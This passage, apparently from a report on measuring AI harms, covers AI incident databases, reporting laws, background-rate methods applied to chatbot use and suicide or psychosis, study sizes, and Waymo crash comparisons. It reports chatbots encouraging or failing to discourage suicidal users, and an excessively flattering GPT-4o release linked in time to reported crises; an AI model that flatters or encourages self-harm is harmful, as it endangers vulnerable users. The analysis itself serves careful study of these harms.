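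Filings also cover some kinds of harm much better than others. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had at least warned of the type of risk involved in an incident, a much easier test. Across 1,901 incidents, companies had disclosed the risk type for 67 per cent of system failures, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to news media or democratic processes. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. That fits Chincholikar and Chawla's result, but the evidence is not fully independent because both studies use the AIID.

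AI companies have internal records of many more events than any public list contains. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Kumar and colleagues' public registry has 487 records. The ratio of these numbers is not a rate of underreporting, because many of the internal incidents happened in tests, some designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most are not known to have caused harm outside the company. The registry also counts a whole campaign as one record.

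### Reporting duties as a source of data

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes mandatory reporting by organisations, voluntary reporting under official guidelines, and citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs. The public AI databases depend mostly on citizen reporting. Other industries get far better coverage by combining channels. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. They cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife in the United States are reported to the aviation regulator. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air-traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added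 details to another 7 per cent.

Bird strikes are easier to report than AI harms. A bird strike happens at a definite moment and often leaves remains on the aircraft, so the crew or a mechanic can identify the cause. Someone who finds a man dead at home cannot see that he had been using a chatbot. A legal duty to report will do little to capture cases in which the person responsible for reporting does not know that AI was involved.

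Existing reporting duties are also narrow. The EU's rules are delayed, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under them will go to different authorities, with no obligation to combine or publish them. California's law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, cover a handful of developers of the most advanced models. They require reports of catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system, so most bank frauds and individual suicides would not have to be reported. Neither law requires the reports to be public.

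*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) raises further doubts about the New York law as a source of data. The law gives some organisations an incentive not to report, and it relies on developers, who cannot observe what happens when other people download an open model and run it on their own computers. Because no standards for AI incident reports exist, two companies could also describe the same failure so differently that nobody could match their reports. Matias and Zhang recommend less burdensome ways to report, duties that extend to the organisations using the models, and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

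Wei and Heim find a tension between learning from incidents and punishing them. A pilot or an engineer who expects a fine has a reason not to report an incident, so other industries often run separate systems for the two purposes. The US aviation regulator has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. AI companies might report more to a body that cannot fine them, but a statistician would still need to know what share of incidents went unreported.

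New reporting duties can also distort trends. If a law raised the share of harms that are recorded from 20 to 60 per cent, the recorded number would triple even if the actual number of harms stayed the same. An analyst would have to compare only years under the same rules, or keep a second series from a source that the law did not affect.

Even complete reports of AI harm could not provide a background rate, because they leave out events without AI. A better use of legal powers might be to improve the general registers of frauds and deaths, which include those events. Banks could add a question about cloned voices to their fraud forms and investigate a random sample of unexplained losses each year. AI companies could supply usage data, under strict privacy rules, for a random sample of deaths and for comparable living people. This data would show chatbot use that no relative had noticed,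 whether or not anyone suspected the chatbot.

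## Comparing observed harm with the background rate: chatbots, suicide and psychosis

With complete registers, an analyst could estimate how many deaths a chatbot adds without deciding the cause of any of them. Graunt did something similar when he subtracted an ordinary year's burials from those of 1625. The calculation starts from the number of deaths to expect if the chatbot made no difference:

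expected events = people exposed × time × background rate

excess = observed events − expected events

In the earlier example of a million chatbot users, the expected number of suicides was 100 and the excess was 10. The method doesn't require cause labels, but it does require a count of every suicide among the users and the rate at which these users would have died by suicide without the chatbot.

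### Cancer patients and vaccinated people

Cancer researchers use this subtraction when they cannot trust the causes on death certificates. Maringe, Pohar Perme and colleagues (2018), in *Explained variation of excess hazard models*, describe how it works. A life table gives the death rate in the general population for people of the same age, sex and region as each patient. Whatever mortality the patients have beyond that rate counts as the effect of the cancer:

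death rate of patients = expected rate from the life table + excess rate

The probability that a particular death was due to the cancer is the excess rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Adding up these probabilities over all the deaths gives an estimate of how many the cancer caused, even though nobody knows which ones.

The estimate depends on the life table. Most lung cancer patients have smoked, and smokers die of heart disease more often than other people, so the method counts some of their heart disease deaths as cancer deaths. This hardly matters for lung cancer. Of the English patients whose records Maringe and colleagues used, 93 per cent died within eight years, and cancer caused nearly 95 per cent of those deaths. If the death rates in the life table were 10 per cent too low, the estimate of cancer deaths would be about half a per cent too high. Among breast cancer patients,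 about 40 per cent of deaths had other causes, so the same error would make the estimate about 7 per cent too high. If a chatbot raised its users' suicide rate by 1 per cent, about 99 of every 100 suicides would be background, and a 10 per cent error in the background rate would be about ten times as large as the effect.

Vaccine safety agencies make the same comparison over a shorter period. Suppose 10 million people receive a vaccine, and 1.5 in 100,000 people develop a nerve disorder each year anyway. About 17 of those vaccinated would develop it by coincidence in the six weeks after the injection. Twenty reports would be unremarkable, but 60 would justify an investigation. Ten reports would not rule out harm from the vaccine, because doctors may not have reported every case.

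Vaccine researchers also use self-controlled designs, which compare each patient's weeks after vaccination with that patient's other weeks. Genes, sex and chronic illness are the same in both periods, so they cannot explain a difference. One could adapt the design to psychosis by studying, for example, 100 people who were each hospitalized for it once during a year and each used a chatbot heavily for 13 weeks of that year. If the chatbot made no difference, about 25 of the admissions would fall in the weeks of heavy use. If 40 did, the admission rate during heavy use would be twice the rate in the other 39 weeks.

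A bad month could still produce that result even if the chatbot did no harm, since someone who has stopped sleeping may both chat all night and become psychotic. This is less of a problem for vaccines, because the date of a vaccination depends much less on how the patient has been feeling. The design is harder still to use for suicide, because a death leaves no later weeks for comparison.

### 72,000 deaths without any effect

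ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). Worldwide, about 9 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate and the chatbot had no effect on them, the expected number would be:

800,000,000 × 1 year × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000

A 1 per cent rise or fall in risk would add or prevent 720 deaths a year. The user base has since grown. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure of 900 million weekly users from February 2026. With that many users, the expected number of deaths would be 81,000 a year, and a 1 per cent change in risk would add or prevent 810.

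Chance alone would not hide a 1 per cent rise of 720 deaths, since random variation would move a total of 72,000 by more than about 530 in only one year in twenty. Error in the background rate is a bigger problem. About 18 per cent of ChatGPT's users live in the United States, where some 49,000 people died by suicide in 2023, or about 14.6 per 100,000. Applying the American rate to those users and 9 per 100,000 to everyone else raises the expected number from 72,000 to about 80,000, a change eleven times as large as the 1 per cent rise. Age, sex, income and health would require further corrections, and the necessary data about users are not public.

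Nobody has counted the suicides among ChatGPT users, so there is no observed total from which to subtract the 72,000.

The publicised cases cannot replace that count. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, the review of news reports described earlier, found 36 people who had experienced a psychiatric crisis of any kind. Even if all 36 had died and the chatbot had caused every death, they would be only 0.05 per cent of 72,000. A 1 per cent rise would be 720 deaths, leaving 684 that no journalist had connected with a chatbot, which is quite possible given how few deaths reach the news.

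But a few dozen cases could come to light even if chatbots had no effect. If one in twenty of the 72,000 had mentioned suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, 3,600 families a year could find such a conversation on a relative's phone. If journalists heard about just one in a hundred of these, they could write 36 stories. The reported cases are therefore compatible with chatbots raising the number of suicides by 1 per cent, leaving it unchanged or lowering it.

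### What the figures from OpenAI measure

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a September 2025 interview that about 1,500 people a week may talk to ChatGPT and still die by suicide. He calculated this by taking a tenth of a worldwide figure of 15,000 suicides a week, assuming that a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT. Over a year this comes to 78,000, close to the 72,000 above because it is the same calculation with slightly different inputs. The estimate would be the same whatever people used ChatGPT for, so it doesn't measure how many of the 1,500 discussed suicide with the chatbot, how many died because of it, or how many other people it helped to stay alive.

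A month later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) used data from actual conversations to estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. At the background rate, about 1,400 users would die by suicide in an average week. Even if all of them were among the 1.2 million, more than 99.8 per cent of that group would not die by suicide that week.

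The 0.15 per cent figure is also an uncertain measure of distress. OpenAI says its detection system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that small differences in measurement can change the result considerably. If the system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 users, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The system also misses people who hide their intentions. There is no comparable figure for people who do not use ChatGPT, who may express the same thoughts to a friend, in a diary or in a search engine.

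The company's estimate for psychosis has the same gap. It put the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07 per cent, which is 560,000 of 800 million people. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, and at that rate 800 million users would include about 2.7 million people with the illness. All 560,000 could have been ill before they opened an account, or ChatGPT could have made many of them worse.

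### Fewer bad responses per conversation

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate a trend from 2024 to 2025. For each year, they estimated how many conversations involved a person in the United States seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm from a chatbot that encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

The few matching entries described earlier from the incident databases provided only a minimum count. No public source counts the conversations, so the researchers combined partial sources.

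They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and counted the 18 per cent in the United States. To include other chatbots, they divided by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic, which fell from about 75 to about 60 per cent. This gave 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end. They assumed that 0.15 per cent of these users had a relevant conversation each week. Using OpenAI's tests of successive models, they estimated the share of bad responses at about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

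| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

They classified the problem as "mitigating" because exposure rose and harm per conversation fell, although the number of harmful conversations had risen by two-thirds. To test this result, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and drew many random values within those margins. The classification was "mitigating" with a weight of 58.6 per cent, "escalating" with 9.8 per cent and unclassifiable with 31.6 per cent.

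These weights don't show how much depends on a single input. Mengesha and colleagues drew the harm and exposure figures independently, but they had calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives that share again. Errors in the number of users therefore mostly cancel out, and the fall from 60 to 33 per cent comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests.

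OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The estimates of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore probably too high. The direction of the trend is better supported, because OpenAI also estimates that its October update reduced non-compliant responses to suicidal users in real traffic by about 65 per cent. However, OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the clinicians who rated responses for the company agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

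Whether newer chatbots are safer also depends on what counts as a good response. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at the start, nearly always in its first reply, but they differed widely in how long they kept doing so. One stopped after the first refusal in almost every conversation, while another usually continued through all ten.

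The researchers could compare an older and a newer version of five of the chatbots. In all five, the newer version stopped repeating its advice after fewer refusals, and in OpenAI's two pairs the number fell by about half. A test that scores only the first reply would miss this change. The change isn't necessarily for the worse, because nobody has established how often a chatbot should repeat such advice, and the chatbot that repeated it most often seldom asked whether the user was safe once the conversation had moved on.

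Even an exact count of undesired responses would not be enough to work out how many deaths they caused. If one in 10,000 of the 4 million undesired responses in 2025 led to a death that would not otherwise have happened, they caused 400 deaths, or about 0.8 per cent of American suicides. If the proportion was one in a million, they caused four. Estimating deaths prevented from the number of good responses is equally uncertain. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, none of whom reported calling a crisis line that the chatbot had suggested.

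The study by Mengesha and colleagues also has no unexposed group, so it cannot provide a rate ratio. When the researchers applied the method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, the data were too weak for any classification. For voice-clone fraud, they could estimate how many people might be targets, but not how many people criminals had tried to deceive, which is the denominator the bank would also want.

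### Studies of depression and psychosis

In August 2026 Zuromski and colleagues reported that no prospective research had examined how chatbots affect young people's risk of suicide. No published study appears to have examined whether suicide rates changed when chatbots arrived or as their use spread. The closest evidence comparing AI users with non-users concerns depression.

A team led by the psychiatrist Roy Perlis surveyed 20,847 American adults in April and May 2025. MyChesCo's *Daily AI Chatbot Use Linked to Higher Rates of Depression, Study Finds* reports that people who used chatbots daily for personal reasons were more likely than non-users to have at least moderate symptoms of depression. Among people aged 45 to 64, the odds were 50 per cent higher for daily users, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Frequent generative AI use linked to increased depressive symptoms*. The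 survey measured AI use and depression at the same time, so it could not show which came first.

The same researchers then used a different survey, which had questioned some people more than once, for *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026). They imitated a randomised trial by weighting participants so that frequent and infrequent users of AI resembled each other at the start. Of 19,099 people, 2,862 used AI several times a week or more. At follow-up, these frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than infrequent users on a 0-to-27 depression scale (95 per cent confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher), which is evidence against a large average effect in either direction.

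The survey is much weaker evidence about rare harm. If one user in a thousand became worse by ten points, the average would rise by only 0.01. Only 3,109 people, or 16.3 per cent, returned for the follow-up, and anyone who had become seriously ill or died would probably have been missing. The survey also covered AI use at work and school, so many of the frequent users may never have discussed their feelings with a chatbot. Perlis and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out harm to vulnerable people.

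For psychosis, researchers have mostly counted cases without a comparison group. The Danish team mentioned earlier searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including common misspellings, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed the mental health of 38 patients, or about 7 in 10,000. The Vanderbilt study found 1.3 in 10,000, but it counted only worsened psychosis, whereas the Danish team counted harm of any kind.

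*In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on the psychiatrist-written blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a rough estimate of how common AI psychosis is in the wider population. The psychiatrist asked readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of it, and the 4,156 who answered reported 77 cases. He assumed that each reader knew about 150 people well enough to notice, or 623,400 people in all. That gives a rate of one in 8,000, which he rounded to one in 10,000 a year. To check the method, he also asked how many people close to them were identical twins or were named Michael, and the answers came close to the true rates.

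Of the 60 cases that he could classify as at least somewhat delusional, 19 people had already had a psychotic illness, 19 had other risk factors, and 16 had developed odd ideas without becoming clearly psychotic. The other six had become fully psychotic with no known risk factor, which led him to a stricter estimate of one in 100,000 a year.

Psychotic disorders begin in roughly 27 of every 100,000 people a year, so one would expect about 170 new cases a year among 623,400 people even if chatbots caused none of them. Some of those 170 people would have been using a chatbot when they fell ill, and the six cases could easily be among them. If the six were additional cases, the total would rise from 170 to 176, a smaller change than chance typically produces from year to year.

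Timing provides some further evidence, but it has the same weakness. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 accounts of harm that a support group, the Human Line Project, collected through its website form. Four described a death by suicide. Most of the harms with a reported start date began between April and September 2025, soon after OpenAI had released an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o and given ChatGPT memory across conversations. The researchers point out that the number of users was also growing quickly. The group collected the accounts from August 2025 to February 2026, and people may be more likely to report a recent crisis than an old one. Morrin and colleagues treat their results as a warning sign and draw no conclusion about cause.

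### Why users and non-users differ

People in distress may be more likely to use chatbots, which epidemiologists call confounding, and even a small amount of it is enough to produce a misleading result.

Return to the million users with 110 suicides and the million non-users with 100. Suppose that 1 per cent of the non-users are in a severe crisis, that people in such a crisis die by suicide at a rate of 500 per 100,000 a year, and that everyone else dies at about 5 per 100,000. Half of the 100 deaths then come from the small group in crisis. Now suppose that the chatbot does nothing, but that 1.2 per cent of its users are in crisis:

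| | Non-users | Users |
|---|---|---|
| People in crisis | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Suicides among people in crisis | 50 | 60 |
| Suicides among everyone else | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 110 |

The difference between 1 and 1.2 per cent accounts for the entire excess of ten. If 1.02 per cent of users were in crisis instead of 1 per cent, that alone would look like a 1 per cent rise in suicides, and no survey measures distress precisely enough to detect so small a difference.

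Researchers could compare chatbot users and non-users with the same history of illness, but they cannot adjust for distress that people conceal. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* cites a review in which about half of those who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the week or month before their death.

Age is easier to adjust for, but ignoring it would distort a study of psychosis. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites survey data showing that 22 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and psychosis most often begins at these ages. Other differences could hide a harmful effect. If people with jobs and friends use chatbots more than people without them, users would have a lower suicide rate than non-users even if chatbots had no effect.

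The illness may also cause the chatbot use, which is called reverse causation. This could explain why the man in the earlier example spent more hours with the chatbot as he became more hopeless. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, partly because users wanted company or escape. This is evidence that distress leads to heavier use, but heavier use may then deepen the distress. To separate these two effects, researchers would need to measure mood and chatbot use often enough to see which changes first.

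### Deaths that chatbots prevent

The excess is a net figure:

excess = deaths caused − deaths prevented

If the observed number were 72,720 instead of 72,000, chatbots might have caused 720 deaths and prevented none, or caused 3,720 and prevented 3,000. An excess of zero could mean that they have no effect or that large effects cancel out. Someone deciding whether chatbots should be available would want the net figure. A company trying to make its chatbot safer needs to know about the deaths the chatbot causes, because the company might be able to prevent them without losing the benefit to other users.

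Evidence for the benefit comes mainly from what users report. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Three per cent, or about 30 students, reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Zuromski and colleagues make a stronger claim from the same result, that the chatbot had prevented these users from attempting suicide. Suicidal thoughts often pass by themselves, and the survey had no comparison group without a chatbot to show how often. Students whom Replika had harmed may also have stopped using it, or died, before the survey.

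Three per cent of 800 million users would be 24 million people, more than thirty times the number who die by suicide worldwide in a year. So most people whose suicidal thoughts stop during a chat would not otherwise have died.

A conversation with a chatbot may help someone through the night and still do harm later. Zuromski and colleagues warn that young people who feel understood by a chatbot may put off seeking help from a parent or a doctor. A study that measured only how users felt after the conversation would count such a conversation as a success.

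### How large a study would have to be

A direct test would link chatbot accounts to death registers and compare suicide rates among users and similar non-users. The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For two equal groups, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rate ratio RR at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

suicides needed among non-users ≈ 7.85 × (1 + 1 ÷ RR) ÷ (ln RR)²

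where ln is the natural logarithm. With a background rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, this gives:

| True rate ratio | Suicides needed among non-users | People needed in each group for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 250,000 |
| 1.5 | 80 | 800,000 |
| 1.1 | 1,650 | 16.5 million |
| 1.01 | 158,000 | 1.6 billion |

A large health insurer could detect a 50 per cent increase if it knew which of its members used a chatbot. Detecting a 10 per cent increase would take a national system of linked records. No study of this kind will detect a 1 per cent increase, and confounding would overwhelm such a small difference anyway.

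National suicide trends can be studied without linking records, but they fluctuate too much to detect a small effect. If 40 per cent of Americans used chatbots and their suicide risk rose by 1 per cent, annual suicides would rise by about 200, or 0.4 per cent. Suicides rose by nearly 5 per cent from 2020 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Comparing places where a technology arrived at different times works better for large effects. Between 2000 and 2008, a ten per cent increase in the share of residents with broadband led to about 1 per cent fewer suicides in American counties, probably because poverty and unemployment fell. Chatbots could also affect suicide rates through people's jobs and incomes, an effect that would not appear in chat logs.

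A case-control study, which would compare the chatbot accounts of people who died by suicide with those of similar living people, would need far fewer records. If 5 per cent of the living people were heavy users, about 1,000 deaths and 4,000 living people would be enough to detect a 50 per cent increase in the odds of suicide among heavy users. Detecting a 10 per cent increase would require about 21,000 deaths, nearly half the number of suicides in the United States in a year. AI companies and health authorities would have to cooperate. Researchers would still face confounding, but they could look for signs of it. For example, if the people who died had also used search engines or messaging apps more than the living people in their last weeks, a similar rise in chatbot use would probably result from their distress.

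Zuromski and colleagues propose following adolescents at high risk, such as patients leaving a psychiatric ward, and asking them several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they had turned to for support. Participants could also share their chat transcripts. Such a study could be much smaller because the harm is more common in this group. If 10 per cent of the patients attempted suicide during the follow-up, about 800 heavy users and 800 others would be enough to detect a 50 per cent increase. The frequent answers could also show whether suicidal thoughts tend to rise before or after a long chatbot conversation. The results might not apply to the hundreds of millions of users who are not in crisis, but the patients studied may well be the people most at risk.

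Only random assignment would remove confounding. Researchers can't realistically assign people to live without chatbots for years, but a company introducing a new safeguard could give it to a random half of its users first. Suicides are so rare that even a trial with 800 million users would have limited precision. If half of them waited a year for the safeguard, the trial could detect a difference in suicides as small as about 2 per cent. A one-month delay would be easier to justify, but the trial could then detect only differences of about 7 per cent or more. Hospital admissions for self-harm are much more common than suicides, so comparing them would be more precise, if the company let health authorities link its users to their medical records.

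## Automated driving: a case with better records

Studies of driverless taxis in the United States have much of the data that studies of chatbots lack. Companies must report crashes whether or not anyone blames the software, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities. One operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage, so analysts can compare its crash count with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

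### The crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, first issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to listed companies that make or operate automated driving systems or Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system can do all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 system controls steering and speed together, but a human must supervise it throughout.

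A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash had certain results:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
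| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report for this alone |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report for this alone |
| Less damage, but the car struck something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly report | No report for this alone |

The five days start when the company learns of the crash from any source, including a lawsuit or an unverified news story. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

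The rule requires a company to report a crash even if the driver switched the system off 20 seconds before impact. The company must also report some crashes in which its car made no contact but contributed, or allegedly contributed, for example by braking. Unlike the AI Incident Database's but-for test, the rule does not require anyone to judge what would have happened without the system.

Several fields in the report can help establish a cause, such as the car's movement before the crash, the damage to it, and a written narrative. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep parts of the narrative confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was within its intended operating conditions. They do not have to report mileage. NHTSA created the order to find safety defects, and one well-described crash can reveal a defect even without a crash rate.

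### Observed and expected crashes

The main independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), started with 1,692 reports filed under the order from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded those that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a human was driving, as well as two with inadequate narratives. This left 736 incidents.

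Most of these were too minor to compare with police records. Before the 2025 amendment, companies had to report any physical contact, while people rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. The researchers therefore read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 of the 736, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver inside.

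For the background rate, they used police reports from the urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin in the years when Waymo operated there. They left out motorways, which its driverless cars did not yet use. Human drivers had 4.06 crash involvements per million miles, and Waymo's cars had driven 49.957 million miles:

expected crashes = 49.957 × 4.06 = 203

rate ratio = 64 ÷ 203 = 0.32

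excess = 64 − 203 = −139

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate ratio is 0.25 to 0.40. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's miles in that city lowers the expected number to 192 but barely changes the ratio. The advantage varied widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

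These figures count vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, which is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company's record counts its own cars, so comparing it with a national count of crashes makes the company look worse than it is. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, and those crashes involved 3.3 vehicles per million miles.

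The comparison in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) has this mismatch. The paper divides driving incidents from the AI Incident Database by 23.4 million automated miles in California and compares the result, 1.67 per million miles, with 2.1 police-reported crashes per million for human drivers. It advises caution because the incidents include near misses and some happened outside California. The database is also far less complete than the federal reports. That rate implies about 39 incidents over four years, while companies reported 977 nationwide in three and a half.

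### Involvement, cause and excess

The IIHS data give different answers to three questions that news reports about driverless cars often run together:

| Question | Waymo's driverless cars, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|
| Was the system driving? | Yes, in 64 police-reportable crashes |
| Was it the main contributor to the crash? | Yes in 5, maybe in 5, no in 54 |
| Were there more crashes than human drivers would have had? | No, about 139 fewer |

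Waymo's crash count rose from 16 to 47 in 2024, but its driverless mileage more than quadrupled, so crashes per million miles fell from 1.75 to 1.18. A newspaper that accurately reported all 64 crashes without the mileage could leave readers with the impression that the cars are dangerous, and the 2024 increase would have strengthened that impression.

The reduction of 139 crashes is a net figure, like the excess of suicides among chatbot users. If ten of the 64 crashes would not have happened with a human at the wheel, the cars must have avoided 149 others. Despite the lower total, engineers should study those ten, and the victims may have good claims against the company.

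Judging who contributed most to a crash can also miss part of a driverless car's effect. If the car brakes for no good reason and the driver behind runs into it, most people would blame that driver, but the crash might not have happened if a human had been driving the car in front. Comparing crash rates would detect such a problem without assigning fault. In two-vehicle collisions, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, compared with about 22 expected, a rate ratio of 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03). Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front twice, again with about 22 expected. There is no sign that their braking leads to more collisions than human braking, although the reduction in collisions is much smaller when the other driver has to react.

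*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes instead of the rate, which allows it to cover every company that files reports. Among rear-end crashes above a set severity, automated cars were struck about eight times for each time they struck another vehicle, while for human drivers the two are equally common. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers. But shares have the same limitation here as in Graunt's burial lists, because the mix would not change if a company's cars had twice as many crashes of every kind.

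### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo publishes a larger comparison, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in five metropolitan areas. The method comes from studies by its own researchers, the latest of which appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles. The website gives percentages and the number of crashes avoided, from which one can recover the approximate counts:

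| Crashes with | Expected | Observed | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |

The intervals are calculated from these counts and treat the expected numbers as exact, but most of the uncertainty is in the human rate. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Part of the gap comes from a correction for injury crashes not reported to the police. Much of the rest probably comes from geography. The lower IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo starts from the county's crash records and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Dense districts generally have more crashes per mile.

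Waymo's benchmark matches location more closely, and it also makes the company look better. The least favourable comparison for Waymo uses its own injury rate, which includes minor alleged injuries, and the lower human rate from the IIHS. Even then, Waymo's rate is 47 per cent lower in San Francisco and between 50 and 63 per cent lower in Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin. The size of the reduction is therefore uncertain, but Waymo's rate is lower with either benchmark.

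Neither comparison matches Waymo and human driving on every factor. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. About 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of the human crashes. Without mileage broken down by speed limit and hour, nobody can tell how much these differences affect the rates.

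### Objections and replies

The most serious difficulty is that people do not report all their crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes never reach the police. Without any adjustment, Waymo's driverless cars would appear to crash more often than people, because they were in 372 of the 736 crashes, 83 per cent more than the 203 expected from the police-reported human rate. The favourable result depends on the researchers' judgement that 308 of the 372 were too minor to count.

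They would have had to misjudge 139 of those 308 to eliminate the difference. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in all the crashes they had classed as not reportable, and found them in 16 per cent. If that share applied to Waymo's 308, about 49 more crashes would count, raising the total to 113, still 44 per cent below the expected number. Waymo's injury comparison instead raises the human rate, assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and also gives 82 per cent.

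Injury figures may also favour automated cars because an empty car has no occupants to injure. Of the 64 cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty. Jang estimates that occupancy accounts for about 42 per cent of the difference in injury rates between automated and human crashes. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The IIHS data support the reply. In 15 of the 33 crashes with people in the Waymo car, someone was injured or the severity was unknown. If the same share had applied to all 64, there would have been about 29 such crashes, compared with 85 expected from human drivers. That 66 per cent reduction is close to the reduction in crashes of all kinds.

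Fault is also disputed, because all these rates include crashes that other people caused. Waymo says fault is a legal question and refers to insurance claims, which depend more directly on who may be liable. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covered about 25 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving newer cars, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

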